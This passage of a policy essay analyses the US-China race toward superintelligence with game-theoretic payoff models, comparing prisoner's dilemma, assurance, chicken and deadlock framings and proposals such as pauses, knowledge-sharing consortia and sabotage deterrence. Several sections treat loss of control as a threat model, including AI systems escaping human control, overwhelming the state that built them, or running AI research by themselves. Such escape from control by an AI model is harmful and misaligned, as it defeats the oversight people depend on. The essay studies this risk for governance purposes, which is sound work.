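In this model, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger, c, is greater than zero. Mutual restraint is then better than mutual racing, because two racers cancel out each other's efforts and get nothing for the risk. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c and dismiss it as implausible, since it would mean that uncontrolled AGI was good for both countries. But c could also be negative if AGI were valuable and racing brought it sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list faster economic growth and cures for diseases among the standard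 reasons for hurrying. If getting these benefits earlier is worth 2 to each state and the danger subtracts only 1, both prefer mutual racing, and the game is deadlock. The model therefore assumes that states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on what restraint means. In the model, it means developing AGI more slowly and safely, so somebody still develops it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, under which nobody would develop it. In the example with c at 1, a moratorium replaces R with M, the value of a world without the technology. A state that breaks the moratorium while its rival keeps it is certain to be first, so T rises from 7 to 9. Mutual racing is still worth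 5. The game is an assurance game if M is above 9, a prisoner's dilemma if M is between 5 and 9, and deadlock if M is below 5. Stopping altogether therefore creates more temptation to defect than slowing down does, and a state could be willing to do one and not the other.

The game can be a prisoner's dilemma even if AGI is bad for everyone, because g depends only on the gap between A and B. Let A be −1 and B be −9, with x at 0.25 and c at 1 as before. The four payoffs are then −4, −5, −6 and −8. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race although every outcome is a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation and calls it the suicide region. Each player would rather lead than follow, so both rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off. This is meant to explain why the United States and China are speeding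 up, although the standard theory of investment under uncertainty implies that players should wait when a technology is this unpredictable.

The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That doesn't follow in a game played once, if both states can stop. With A at −1, a state whose rival keeps the pause would get 0 by keeping it too, and −2 by breaking it (its prize of −1, less the cost of 1). A state that trusts its rival to keep the pause therefore has no reason to break it. Fear that the rival will break it could still ruin the pause, since a state that kept it alone would get −10. This makes the game an assurance game.

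In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only whether it restrains itself. In a single round, restraint would be rational only if c exceeded g and each state were confident enough that the other would also hold back.

### Wanting to be ahead

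In the RAND model, states want the prize for being first. They might also care about power in itself, which is always relative to someone else's. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability. The rivalry coefficient, ψ, is above zero whenever the rival's strength counts against the state. They assume that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, slows capability growth. Each state then cuts alignment work to the lowest level it can, and the world ends up with less of it than would be best for everyone. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma.

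Their formula alone does not guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 3 if it races and 2 if it restrains itself. The payoffs for two values of ψ are as follows.

| Outcome for one state | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 2 | −1 |
| Both restrain (R) | 1 | −2 |
| Both race (P) | 1.5 | −3 |
| Restrains alone (S) | 0.5 | −4 |

Racing is the dominant strategy, and would be even if ψ were zero, because a state's choice changes only its own capability. But when ψ is 0.5, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, which means a state would give up some of its own capability to deprive its rival of an equal amount. A government might make that trade if it saw AI mainly as a weapon in its rival's hands, but probably not if it wanted AI for medicine and economic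 growth.

The formula leaves out the danger of misaligned AI, although that danger is why Catalini and colleagues worry about the race. They say governments treat it as distant, while the threat of a stronger opponent is immediate. Adding the danger of misalignment changes the result. If both states lose c when either races, as in the RAND model, and ψ stays at 0.5, the game is deadlock when c is below 0.5, a prisoner's dilemma when c is between 0.5 and 1, and an assurance game when c is above 1.

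More rivalry lowers the first of these limits, because a state that resents its rival's progress gains less from a race in which both advance. The second limit stays at 1 whatever the value of ψ, so a large enough danger still removes temptation when rivalry is intense. More rivalry can turn a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, and in that narrow sense it gives two states more reason to want an agreement.

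### Sabotage

A state can also try to be first by slowing its rival down, which export controls do openly and cyberattacks could do in secret. In a second RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China with sabotage among their possible policies. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant strategies lead to mutual sabotage.

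Root and Abraham and colleagues both describe a prisoner's dilemma, but the bad outcomes differ. Two states that race reach advanced AI sooner and take more risks on the way, whereas two that sabotage each other may both reach it later. For someone mainly worried about loss of control, successful mutual sabotage could be better than peaceful competition, provided that it didn't start a war. Root's result therefore does not show that states will speed up, and it doesn't independently support the conclusion that they are trapped in a race.

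Root then adds three complications to the model: the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. All three make competition fiercer and the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually allows rivals to cooperate. The final version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

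The quantities of the one-shot model can also describe this sequence. Wonder weapons widen the gap between A and B, so they raise g, which increases both temptation and fear. The accumulating risks raise c. The moves differ between the two RAND studies, but in both, cooperation depends on whether the shared danger grows large enough to outweigh the advantage of winning.

Sabotage can also enforce restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If such attacks were certain to succeed, a state could not win dominance by racing alone, and T would fall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this kind of deterrence deserves study but doubt that it could last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge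 data centres that make easy targets, and a state that could no longer sabotage a project by stealth might turn to missiles.

Other RAND researchers have addressed the same worry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) reports first observations from Breakwater, a game it designed to find out when rivals might attack each other's AI projects. The actions that players consider include cyberattacks and military force.

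### How much better is first than second?

All these versions of the argument depend heavily on the premise that being first is worth a great deal. With x at 0.25 and c at 1, the RAND model produces a prisoner's dilemma only if A − B is greater than 4, and in the original example A − B is 8. If B were 7 instead of 2, g would be only 0.75, and the two states would be in an assurance game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be decisive. Progress may be more continuous than people who favour racing seem to think, with no single threshold that gives whoever crosses it power over everyone below. An AI system at level 30 might allow its owner to dominate a rival whose best system is at level 15, but not a rival only slightly behind. The length of the lead would then matter most, and a race between two capable states could well end with a short one.

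They give several reasons why a long lead would be hard to get. Each further improvement may take more resources than the last, which would make catching up easier than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its own system on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's model. In 2025, most observers placed the leading AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A government that expected its rival to win soon might also attack the rival's data centres.

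Even an AI far ahead of its rivals might not quickly bring military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think such a rapid shift is unlikely. A state would still have to manufacture drones and other weapons in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

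The best reply is that AI could speed up AI research. If each system helps to build a better one, a lead of a few months might grow enormously before the rival could copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility, but answer that such rapid progress would also make it harder for the leader to control its systems. A government that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the same objection to the whole idea of a race, which it argues rests on an unstated assumption that AGI will be controllable and will give power to the state that builds it.

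This answer depends on the case for expecting loss of control, so it will not persuade a government that is confident in its engineers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their other points are inconclusive, since AI might strengthen cyber defences and nobody knows how far states would go to stop a rival. Their arguments make a decisive advantage less likely but do not rule it out, and even a modest chance of world domination could keep the expected gap between A and B large.

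They sum up by lowering P from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and T from 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. R is still 3 and S is still 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint. But racing is still never worse than restraint. Both give 3 if the rival restrains itself, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will restrain itself should therefore still race.

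Their own arguments support a larger change. A single reckless developer can also cause a catastrophe, so the danger should lower T and S as well as P. And if winning isn't decisive, losing isn't either, which should raise S. Suppose we subtract one point from T, S and P for the danger, subtract another from T because the prize is weaker, and add one to S because defeat is milder. The result is a true assurance game, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone.

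Coming second could even have advantages. Abraham and colleagues call it plausible that lagging developers would benefit from the leader's efforts, and they cite a proposal that Europe should aim to be a "smart second mover". They say that a second-mover advantage would change the game, but they don't work out how. Swapping A and B in their formulas, so that the first state gets 2 and the second gets 10, shows the effect. With c at 1, the game becomes harmony, because a state does better by restraining whether its rival restrains (6 against 3) or races (7 against 5).

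A complete reversal is implausible for a technology that might bring military dominance, but the gap could more plausibly be smaller, at least for the economic benefits. B represents what a country gains by adopting AGI after another country has developed it, and countries differ in how well they adopt technology. Abraham and colleagues say there is evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models. If so, second place could be worth more to China than to the United States.

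Abraham and colleagues also question the premise that racing raises the chance of being first. A state that races could have minor accidents, and a public backlash could then stall it. In the model, this would raise x. If x rose above one half and first place were still better than second, racing would lower a state's chance of coming first, and restraint would again be the better move whatever the rival did.

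Governments can only act on the advantage they expect, and that expectation may be wrong. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The political scientist Karl Mueller warns in RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026) that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race can do harm. He and his colleague David Frelinger think such expectations make countries less predictable and misunderstandings more likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, therefore advise the United States to put avoiding a strategic disaster first, but they don't ask it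 to slow down.

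## The argument that the AI race is an assurance game

If a state wins a race to superintelligence but nobody can control the system, the winner suffers along with everyone else. A government that took this danger seriously might not want to race if its rival held back, but might still race for fear that the rival would get there first. Those are the preferences of an assurance game, and some writers argue that the United States and China would have them if they understood the risks.

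Catastrophic risk turns the race into an assurance game only if the danger also falls on a state that races alone, and is large enough to push the payoff for racing alone (T) below the payoff for mutual restraint (R). When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first revise their matrix for catastrophic risk, they lower only the payoff for mutual racing (P). Racing remains the dominant strategy, although the two states now lose more when both race.

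The idea that fear alone can drive an arms race is much older than the worry about AI. In a 1978 article, Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race this way, because each arms in case the other attacks, and then sees the other's weapons as a reason to buy more. Reassurance could end such a race, but it would not work if either state were arming for conquest.

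Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, raises similar doubts about AI. She grants that AI developers say they are racing and are visibly going fast. But she argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", and that a group can race hard without having checked whether the prize is worth winning.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the assurance game a trust dilemma, citing Jervis. Their case starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing already make: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be disastrous, even for the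 state in front.

One danger is war. To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. The rival would not attack if it were unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. Secrecy could also protect the project, but Katzke and Futerman think its energy use, supply chains and staff would give it away. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be very close, and neither side could spare time for safety. Good security against spies also raises the risk of attack, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

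Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it. It would be more likely because a decisive lead requires a sudden leap in capability. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then fail, and developers would have little time to find new ones.

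Even a system that obeyed its operators could be dangerous at home. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely. An American project meant to defend democracy could therefore end it. This danger is weaker evidence about the payoffs than the other two, because leaders decide whether to race, and a leader who expected to control the system might count the extra power as a benefit.

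The assumption of a decisive advantage raises both the prize and the danger of racing, so it can't show by itself that the danger outweighs the prize. The assumption that states care only about survival removes the temptation to race alone, because such a state gains nothing by dominating a rival that isn't building superintelligence and so poses no new threat. Racing alone would add a danger without removing one, so even a small risk would make its payoff (T) lower than the payoff from mutual restraint (R). Katzke and Futerman can therefore say that their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly.

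A state that also wants power will weigh the power it could gain against the risk. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". If governments value superiority for more than protection, a small risk will not deter them, so the argument needs an estimate of the size of the risk.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a matrix, shown here with the moves renamed.

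| | Restrains | Races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Races | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, the matrix is a harmony game, not an assurance game. If the other player races, the row player gets 2 by restraining and 1 by racing. If the other player restrains, the row player gets 10 by restraining and 0 by racing. Restraint is therefore the dominant strategy, and neither player needs to trust the other. The accompanying text, however, describes a game in which each player should race if the other does. The numbers fit that description only if the column player's payoff is listed first, which gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

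### How large the risk must be

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, Papenhausen (2026) works out how much risk it takes to remove the temptation to race. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. Ash wrote that states can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but making AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so once a rival has secretly built a controllable system, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

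Papenhausen replies that building nuclear weapons and firing them are different games. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma if, for example, it costs 1 and a state that has them can take 2 from one that hasn't. Building alone is then worth 1, mutual restraint 0, mutual building −1, and restraint against a builder −2. Firing them is an assurance game if both sides can retaliate. In Papenhausen's example, a state gets 0 if nobody fires, −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, −4 if both strike, and −5 if it holds back while the other strikes. If making AGI really is the same as firing it, the AI race may resemble the second game, with loss of control in place of retaliation.

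The model for AI has two equal states, and each can try to build superintelligence or not. If neither tries, both get 0. The first to succeed loses control of its system with probability q, in which case both states lose D. If it keeps control, it gains W and the other state loses W. When both try, each has an even chance of being first, so the gains and losses of W cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of losing D.

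The table gives the payoffs when W is 1 and D is 9.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Restrains alone (S) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5 percent risk, the payoffs rank T, R, P, S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a state would rather have mutual restraint than race alone, so the game is an assurance game. The game changes when racing alone is worth 0, that is, when (1 − q)W = qD, or q = W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It is 50 percent or higher only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

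The threshold doesn't depend on the payoff for losing the race. If both states stop, neither can lose, so fear of defeat gives a state no reason to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. In the RAND model, one side still loses even if both hold back, so a state that dreads defeat may speed up against a rival that is showing restraint. Such a state could find a complete halt easier to accept than a slowdown, if it trusted its rival to observe the halt.

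Ash's point about secret building still applies in another form. A rival that builds puts both states at risk, and in this model a state doesn't reduce that risk by holding back. The risk therefore cancels out of the state's choice, and building too is better at any risk below 100 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that the risk cancels out in this way for the race as a whole. The threshold shows when a state would keep an agreement that its rival is keeping, but it gives a state no reason to stop while its rival builds.

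That result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system matters. In a comment under the post, Papenhausen accepts that the game can become harmony if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Suppose both projects run to completion and each has an independent 20 percent chance of going wrong. The risk from mutual racing is then 36 percent, and P falls to −3.24, below the −2.60 for restraining alone. Each state should then restrain itself whether or not its rival does, because a second project would add more danger than it is worth. With D still at 9, the fear disappears once the risk per project passes 11 percent, so the game is an assurance game only between 10 and 11 percent. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since two racers would probably use similar methods and make similar mistakes, but so is Papenhausen's, under which a second racer adds no risk.

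Roussel and colleagues also find that the race is an assurance game only when the harm from a catastrophe falls within a certain range. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and they measure the harm, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Under their formulas, two equally capable states are in an assurance game when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, provided that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause whatever the other does.

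Fear can disappear in the model because a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and of doing so safely. Pausing therefore lowers the total risk. This is odd in an argument for a moratorium, since a state that had really stopped could not win. So the upper limit is better evidence about a slowdown than about a ban.

### Critical trust

Even when both states prefer mutual restraint to everything else, each has to decide whether to rely on the other. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice if p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), or in other words if p is greater than

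(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

This is the general formula for critical trust. The larger the state's fear (P − S) relative to what it loses by racing when the rival holds back (R − T), the more confident it has to be that the rival will hold back.

| Payoffs | P − S | R − T | Critical trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's matrix | 1 | 8 | 1/9, or 0.11 |
| Papenhausen's model, 20% risk | 0.8 | 1 | 0.44 |
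| RAND model, c = 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3, or 0.67 |

All three are assurance games, but a state with the payoffs in the first row should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, while a state with those in the last row should race even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back. Calling the race an assurance game therefore leaves open whether restraint is easy or hard. The numbers aren't estimates of what real governments want, so they can't be used to work out how much trust the United States and China would need.

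*The Manhattan Trap* also contains an example that is much less encouraging than its matrix. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, and it considers a Chinese victory no better than loss of control. Waiting is therefore twice as risky as racing, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state concerned with its survival would race. It would do so even though it believes China would probably hold back, because it is only 80 percent confident of this and its critical trust is 90 percent. The critical trust for the paper's matrix is 11 percent.

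In Papenhausen's model, critical trust simplifies to (1 − q)W/(qD). Just past the threshold where the race becomes an assurance game, a state must be almost certain that its rival will cooperate. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that sees a 12 percent risk needs to be 81 percent sure. An even chance is enough only when the risk passes 18 percent. Papenhausen calls an agreement feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, wherever the game is an assurance game, and adds that the hard part is verification and assurance. This is very hard when the risk is not far above 10 percent.

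An assurance game can therefore end in the same race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each state has the RAND payoffs in the table and is 60 percent sure that the other will restrain. That is less than the two-thirds needed to justify restraint, so both race and get 3 instead of 6, even though both would prefer mutual restraint and neither has misjudged the other's wishes by much. Each can then point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to race. Even a state with no doubts about its rival's intentions may race because it thinks the rival distrusts it.

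*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, gives trust a similar role in a model of two competing firms. Developing the technology raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits, and neither firm can be sure that the other is rational. Clark (2026) summarises the results in *Import AI 468*. When trust is low, the firms always race until the disaster happens. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. As trust becomes high, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks toward zero. Firms are not states, but the intermediate case presents the same difficulty as an assurance game, with players who can stop at any time. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

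A low expected payoff from AGI doesn't guarantee restraint either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms, and finds that above a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

### Making restraint worth more

The danger of racing removes the temptation to defect by lowering T. Raising R could also remove it, and *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a way to do that. Roussel and colleagues group Young's paper with Katzke and Futerman's as an argument that the race is a trust dilemma. But Young warns that AGI development "may become a prisoner's dilemma" without intervention, and the paper is largely about how to prevent that.

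Young compares the contest to passengers who fight over a steering wheel and may crash the car before it gets anywhere. States and companies could fight over AGI before anyone has built it. Young proposes a consortium whose members share safety work, trained models and other technical knowledge. Each contribution makes the pool more valuable, so membership becomes more attractive as others join. A developer that leaves to race alone loses access to the pool.

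In the RAND model, sharing knowledge could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With c at 1, racing alone is worth 7 and mutual restraint (R) is worth 6, so each state is tempted to race even if the other restrains itself. If two states that restrain themselves also pool their knowledge, and this is worth an extra 2 to each, R rises to 8 and that temptation disappears. Each state still has reason to fear restraining itself alone, which is worth 3 (S), while mutual racing is worth 5 (P). It therefore needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint before doing so itself.

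In Young's own model, many players meet repeatedly, and cooperation depends on large benefits from sharing, affordable verification and credible punishment. The first and last of these conditions are in tension, because players have to mind their rivals' progress enough for punishment to hurt, but not so much that sharing knowledge with them stops being worthwhile. Young shows how cooperation might benefit the players, but the proof is only a sketch. It also relies on a theorem for players who can observe each other perfectly, whereas audits in the model catch a cheat only 80 percent of the time, so it doesn't establish that cooperation would survive imperfect inspections.

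### What leaders believe and want

All these models use the risk as the players see it. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent is in the prisoner's dilemma column of Papenhausen's table, even if the true figure is 20 percent. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that states are likely to remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing starts as one too, but everyone can see the catch shrink, and the reward for cheating shrinks with it. A lead in AI keeps its value, and rivals can't easily see each other's safety failures. The first state to reach AGI may also end the game, so nobody would learn from earlier rounds.

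The essay accepts that the game becomes a stag hunt if racers expect to lose control of what they build. It therefore agrees with Papenhausen that this is the belief that matters, but disagrees about whether leaders will come to hold it. It also identifies a weakness in the comparison with nuclear retaliation. A government contemplating a nuclear strike knows that the other side means to hit back. Experts disagree about how likely a government is to lose control of AGI, so a confident government can dismiss the risk.

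Papenhausen answers that many decision-makers do take the risk seriously. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 percent or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. But company heads do not set national policy, and mentioning a risk in a speech doesn't show how likely Xi thinks it is. A 10 percent risk may also be too low to support the argument. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is exactly the threshold, and a state would have to be certain that its rival would hold back for restraint to be even as good as racing.

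Researchers' estimates give the argument more support. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. But both governments would have to be persuaded. Suppose one sees a 5 percent risk and the other 20 percent. The first will race whatever the other does, and the second, though it would prefer to stop, will race too if it expects this, because it values both racing at −1.8 and restraining alone at −2.6.

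Some leaders may accept that the risk is high and still think that defeat would be as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman say that their argument doesn't require governments to think like Compton, and Papenhausen's model partly supports them. If losing the race is worth −9, the same as doom, and the risk stays at 20 percent, T is still −1 and R is still 0, so there is no temptation to defect and the race remains an assurance game. But P falls to −5 and S to −9, which raises critical trust from 0.44 to 0.80 and makes cooperation much harder to achieve.

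Valuing victory more highly, by contrast, raises the threshold, because the threshold depends on W. One reader of Papenhausen's post pointed out that controlling superintelligence could mean shaping the whole future and, for an individual leader, living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that government officials probably don't think about life extension, though heads of AI companies might. If such hopes made winning as good as doom is bad, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and Ash would be right.

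The model also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If leaders thought that coming second would leave their country no worse off than today, low risks would produce a third game, deadlock, in which both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. With W at 1 and D at 9, this would happen at any risk below about 5 percent, because each state would have an even chance of a large gain and would lose nothing by coming second. The prisoner's dilemma would then cover only the risks between about 5 and 10 percent.

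## When the AI race is a game of chicken

In a game of chicken, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a state should hold back if it is certain that its rival will race. The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in a 1971 article, *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*, and associated chicken with crises, in which each side tries to make the other give way. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state gains nothing by looking determined, because its rival will race anyway. In chicken, if a state convinces its rival that it will race whatever happens, the rival's best choice is to hold back. Both sides therefore want to look committed, and whoever commits first has the advantage. In a well-known example, two drivers speed toward each other, and one throws his steering wheel out of the window to show that he can no longer swerve. If both drivers do this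 at once, or if one doesn't see the other do it, they crash.

### When two racers are more dangerous than one

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken in an appendix and call the conditions for it "generally unrealistic for AGI". They say it could arise if racing made a state less likely to come first, provided that second place was better than first or that racing did the world good. But a better second place doesn't produce chicken. If x is 0.75, A is 2, B is 10 and c is 1, a state that races alone will probably come second, which is what it wants, and T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. If racing did the world good (a negative c), each state might want to do the opposite of its rival, but both would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. That isn't chicken either, because mutual racing is the worst outcome in chicken.

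No values of their four quantities can produce chicken's payoff order of T, R, S, P, which requires temptation without fear. In their model, fear equals g, the expected gain from the extra speed, and temptation equals g − c. There is no fear only if g is below zero, and there can then be temptation only if c is below zero too. But mutual restraint beats mutual racing only if c is above zero.

Chicken is impossible in the model because one racer is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk, but they don't work out how. Suppose that the shared cost is c1 if one state races and c2 if both do. T and S then include the cost c1, and P includes c2, so the two motives for racing become:

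- Temptation (T − R) is g − c1.
- Fear (P − S) is g − (c2 − c1).

The game is chicken when g is greater than c1 but less than c2 − c1, the danger that a second racer adds. Being faster is then worth the danger of racing alone, but not the extra danger of joining a rival that is already racing.

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, g is 2, and different costs give different games.

| c1 | c2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
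|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Assurance |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |

The game can be chicken only if c2 is more than twice c1, meaning that the second racer adds more danger than the first. Otherwise, no value of g lies between c1 and c2 − c1. When this condition holds, a prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken and then into harmony as c1 and c2 grow in proportion. The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game instead if the second racer adds less danger than the first.

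In the chicken row of the table, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back. The game has two equilibria in which one state races and the other holds back, and the payoffs don't determine which state gives way. In a third equilibrium, each state races with a probability of one half, so both race a quarter of the time. The worse the outcome when both race, the less likely each state is to race in this third equilibrium. If c2 were 13 instead of 4, each would race with a probability of one in eleven, and both would race less than 1 percent of the time.

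If accidents at two racing projects are independent, the second project doesn't add enough risk to make the race a game of chicken. In the variation on Papenhausen's model with two independent projects, the second raised the risk of an accident from 20 to 36 percent, which is less than double. It would add even less risk if the projects used similar methods.

Competition could also make each project more dangerous than it would be without rivals. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on this. Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.

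If Brundage is right, the effect could easily be large enough. A lone racer can use some of its lead for testing, while a state in a close race can't. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the probability of a safe system is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research reduces the risk. Suppose a lone racer spends long enough on safety research to cut the risk of disaster to 5 percent. If a close race halves that time, the risk rises to the square root of 0.05, or about 22 percent. Under this formula, halving the time more than doubles the risk whenever the lone racer's risk is below 25 percent.

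Which game it is also depends on how bad a disaster would be. With these risks, and g still at 2, the game is chicken only if each state would lose between about 12 and 40 in a disaster, compared with 8 from coming second instead of first. If the disaster is smaller, racing is worth the risk even if the other state races, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger, racing isn't worth the risk even if the other state holds back, and the game is harmony. Someone who thinks that loss of control would be hundreds of times worse than second place therefore can't use these figures to argue that the race is chicken.

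War might also make two racers much more dangerous than one. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Two states in a close race might both feel this imperative, but a state that has held back may feel it even more strongly, since it has no project of its own to rely on. If such a state would attack a lone racer, the danger of war raises c1 as well as c2, which makes chicken less likely.

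### Threats of sabotage

A state can also try to make its rival give way by threatening to wreck the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would bring a devastating reply. They reason that no great power would let a rival build a system that could dominate it or escape human control. The threatened power would first sabotage the project covertly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and bomb the rival's data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to bid for superintelligence.

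The proposal includes measures to make these threats less dangerous. States would set out in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond, and would let each other verify what their data centres were doing. One activity they would try to deter is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the most plausible route to a decisive lead and also a likely way to lose control of the systems.

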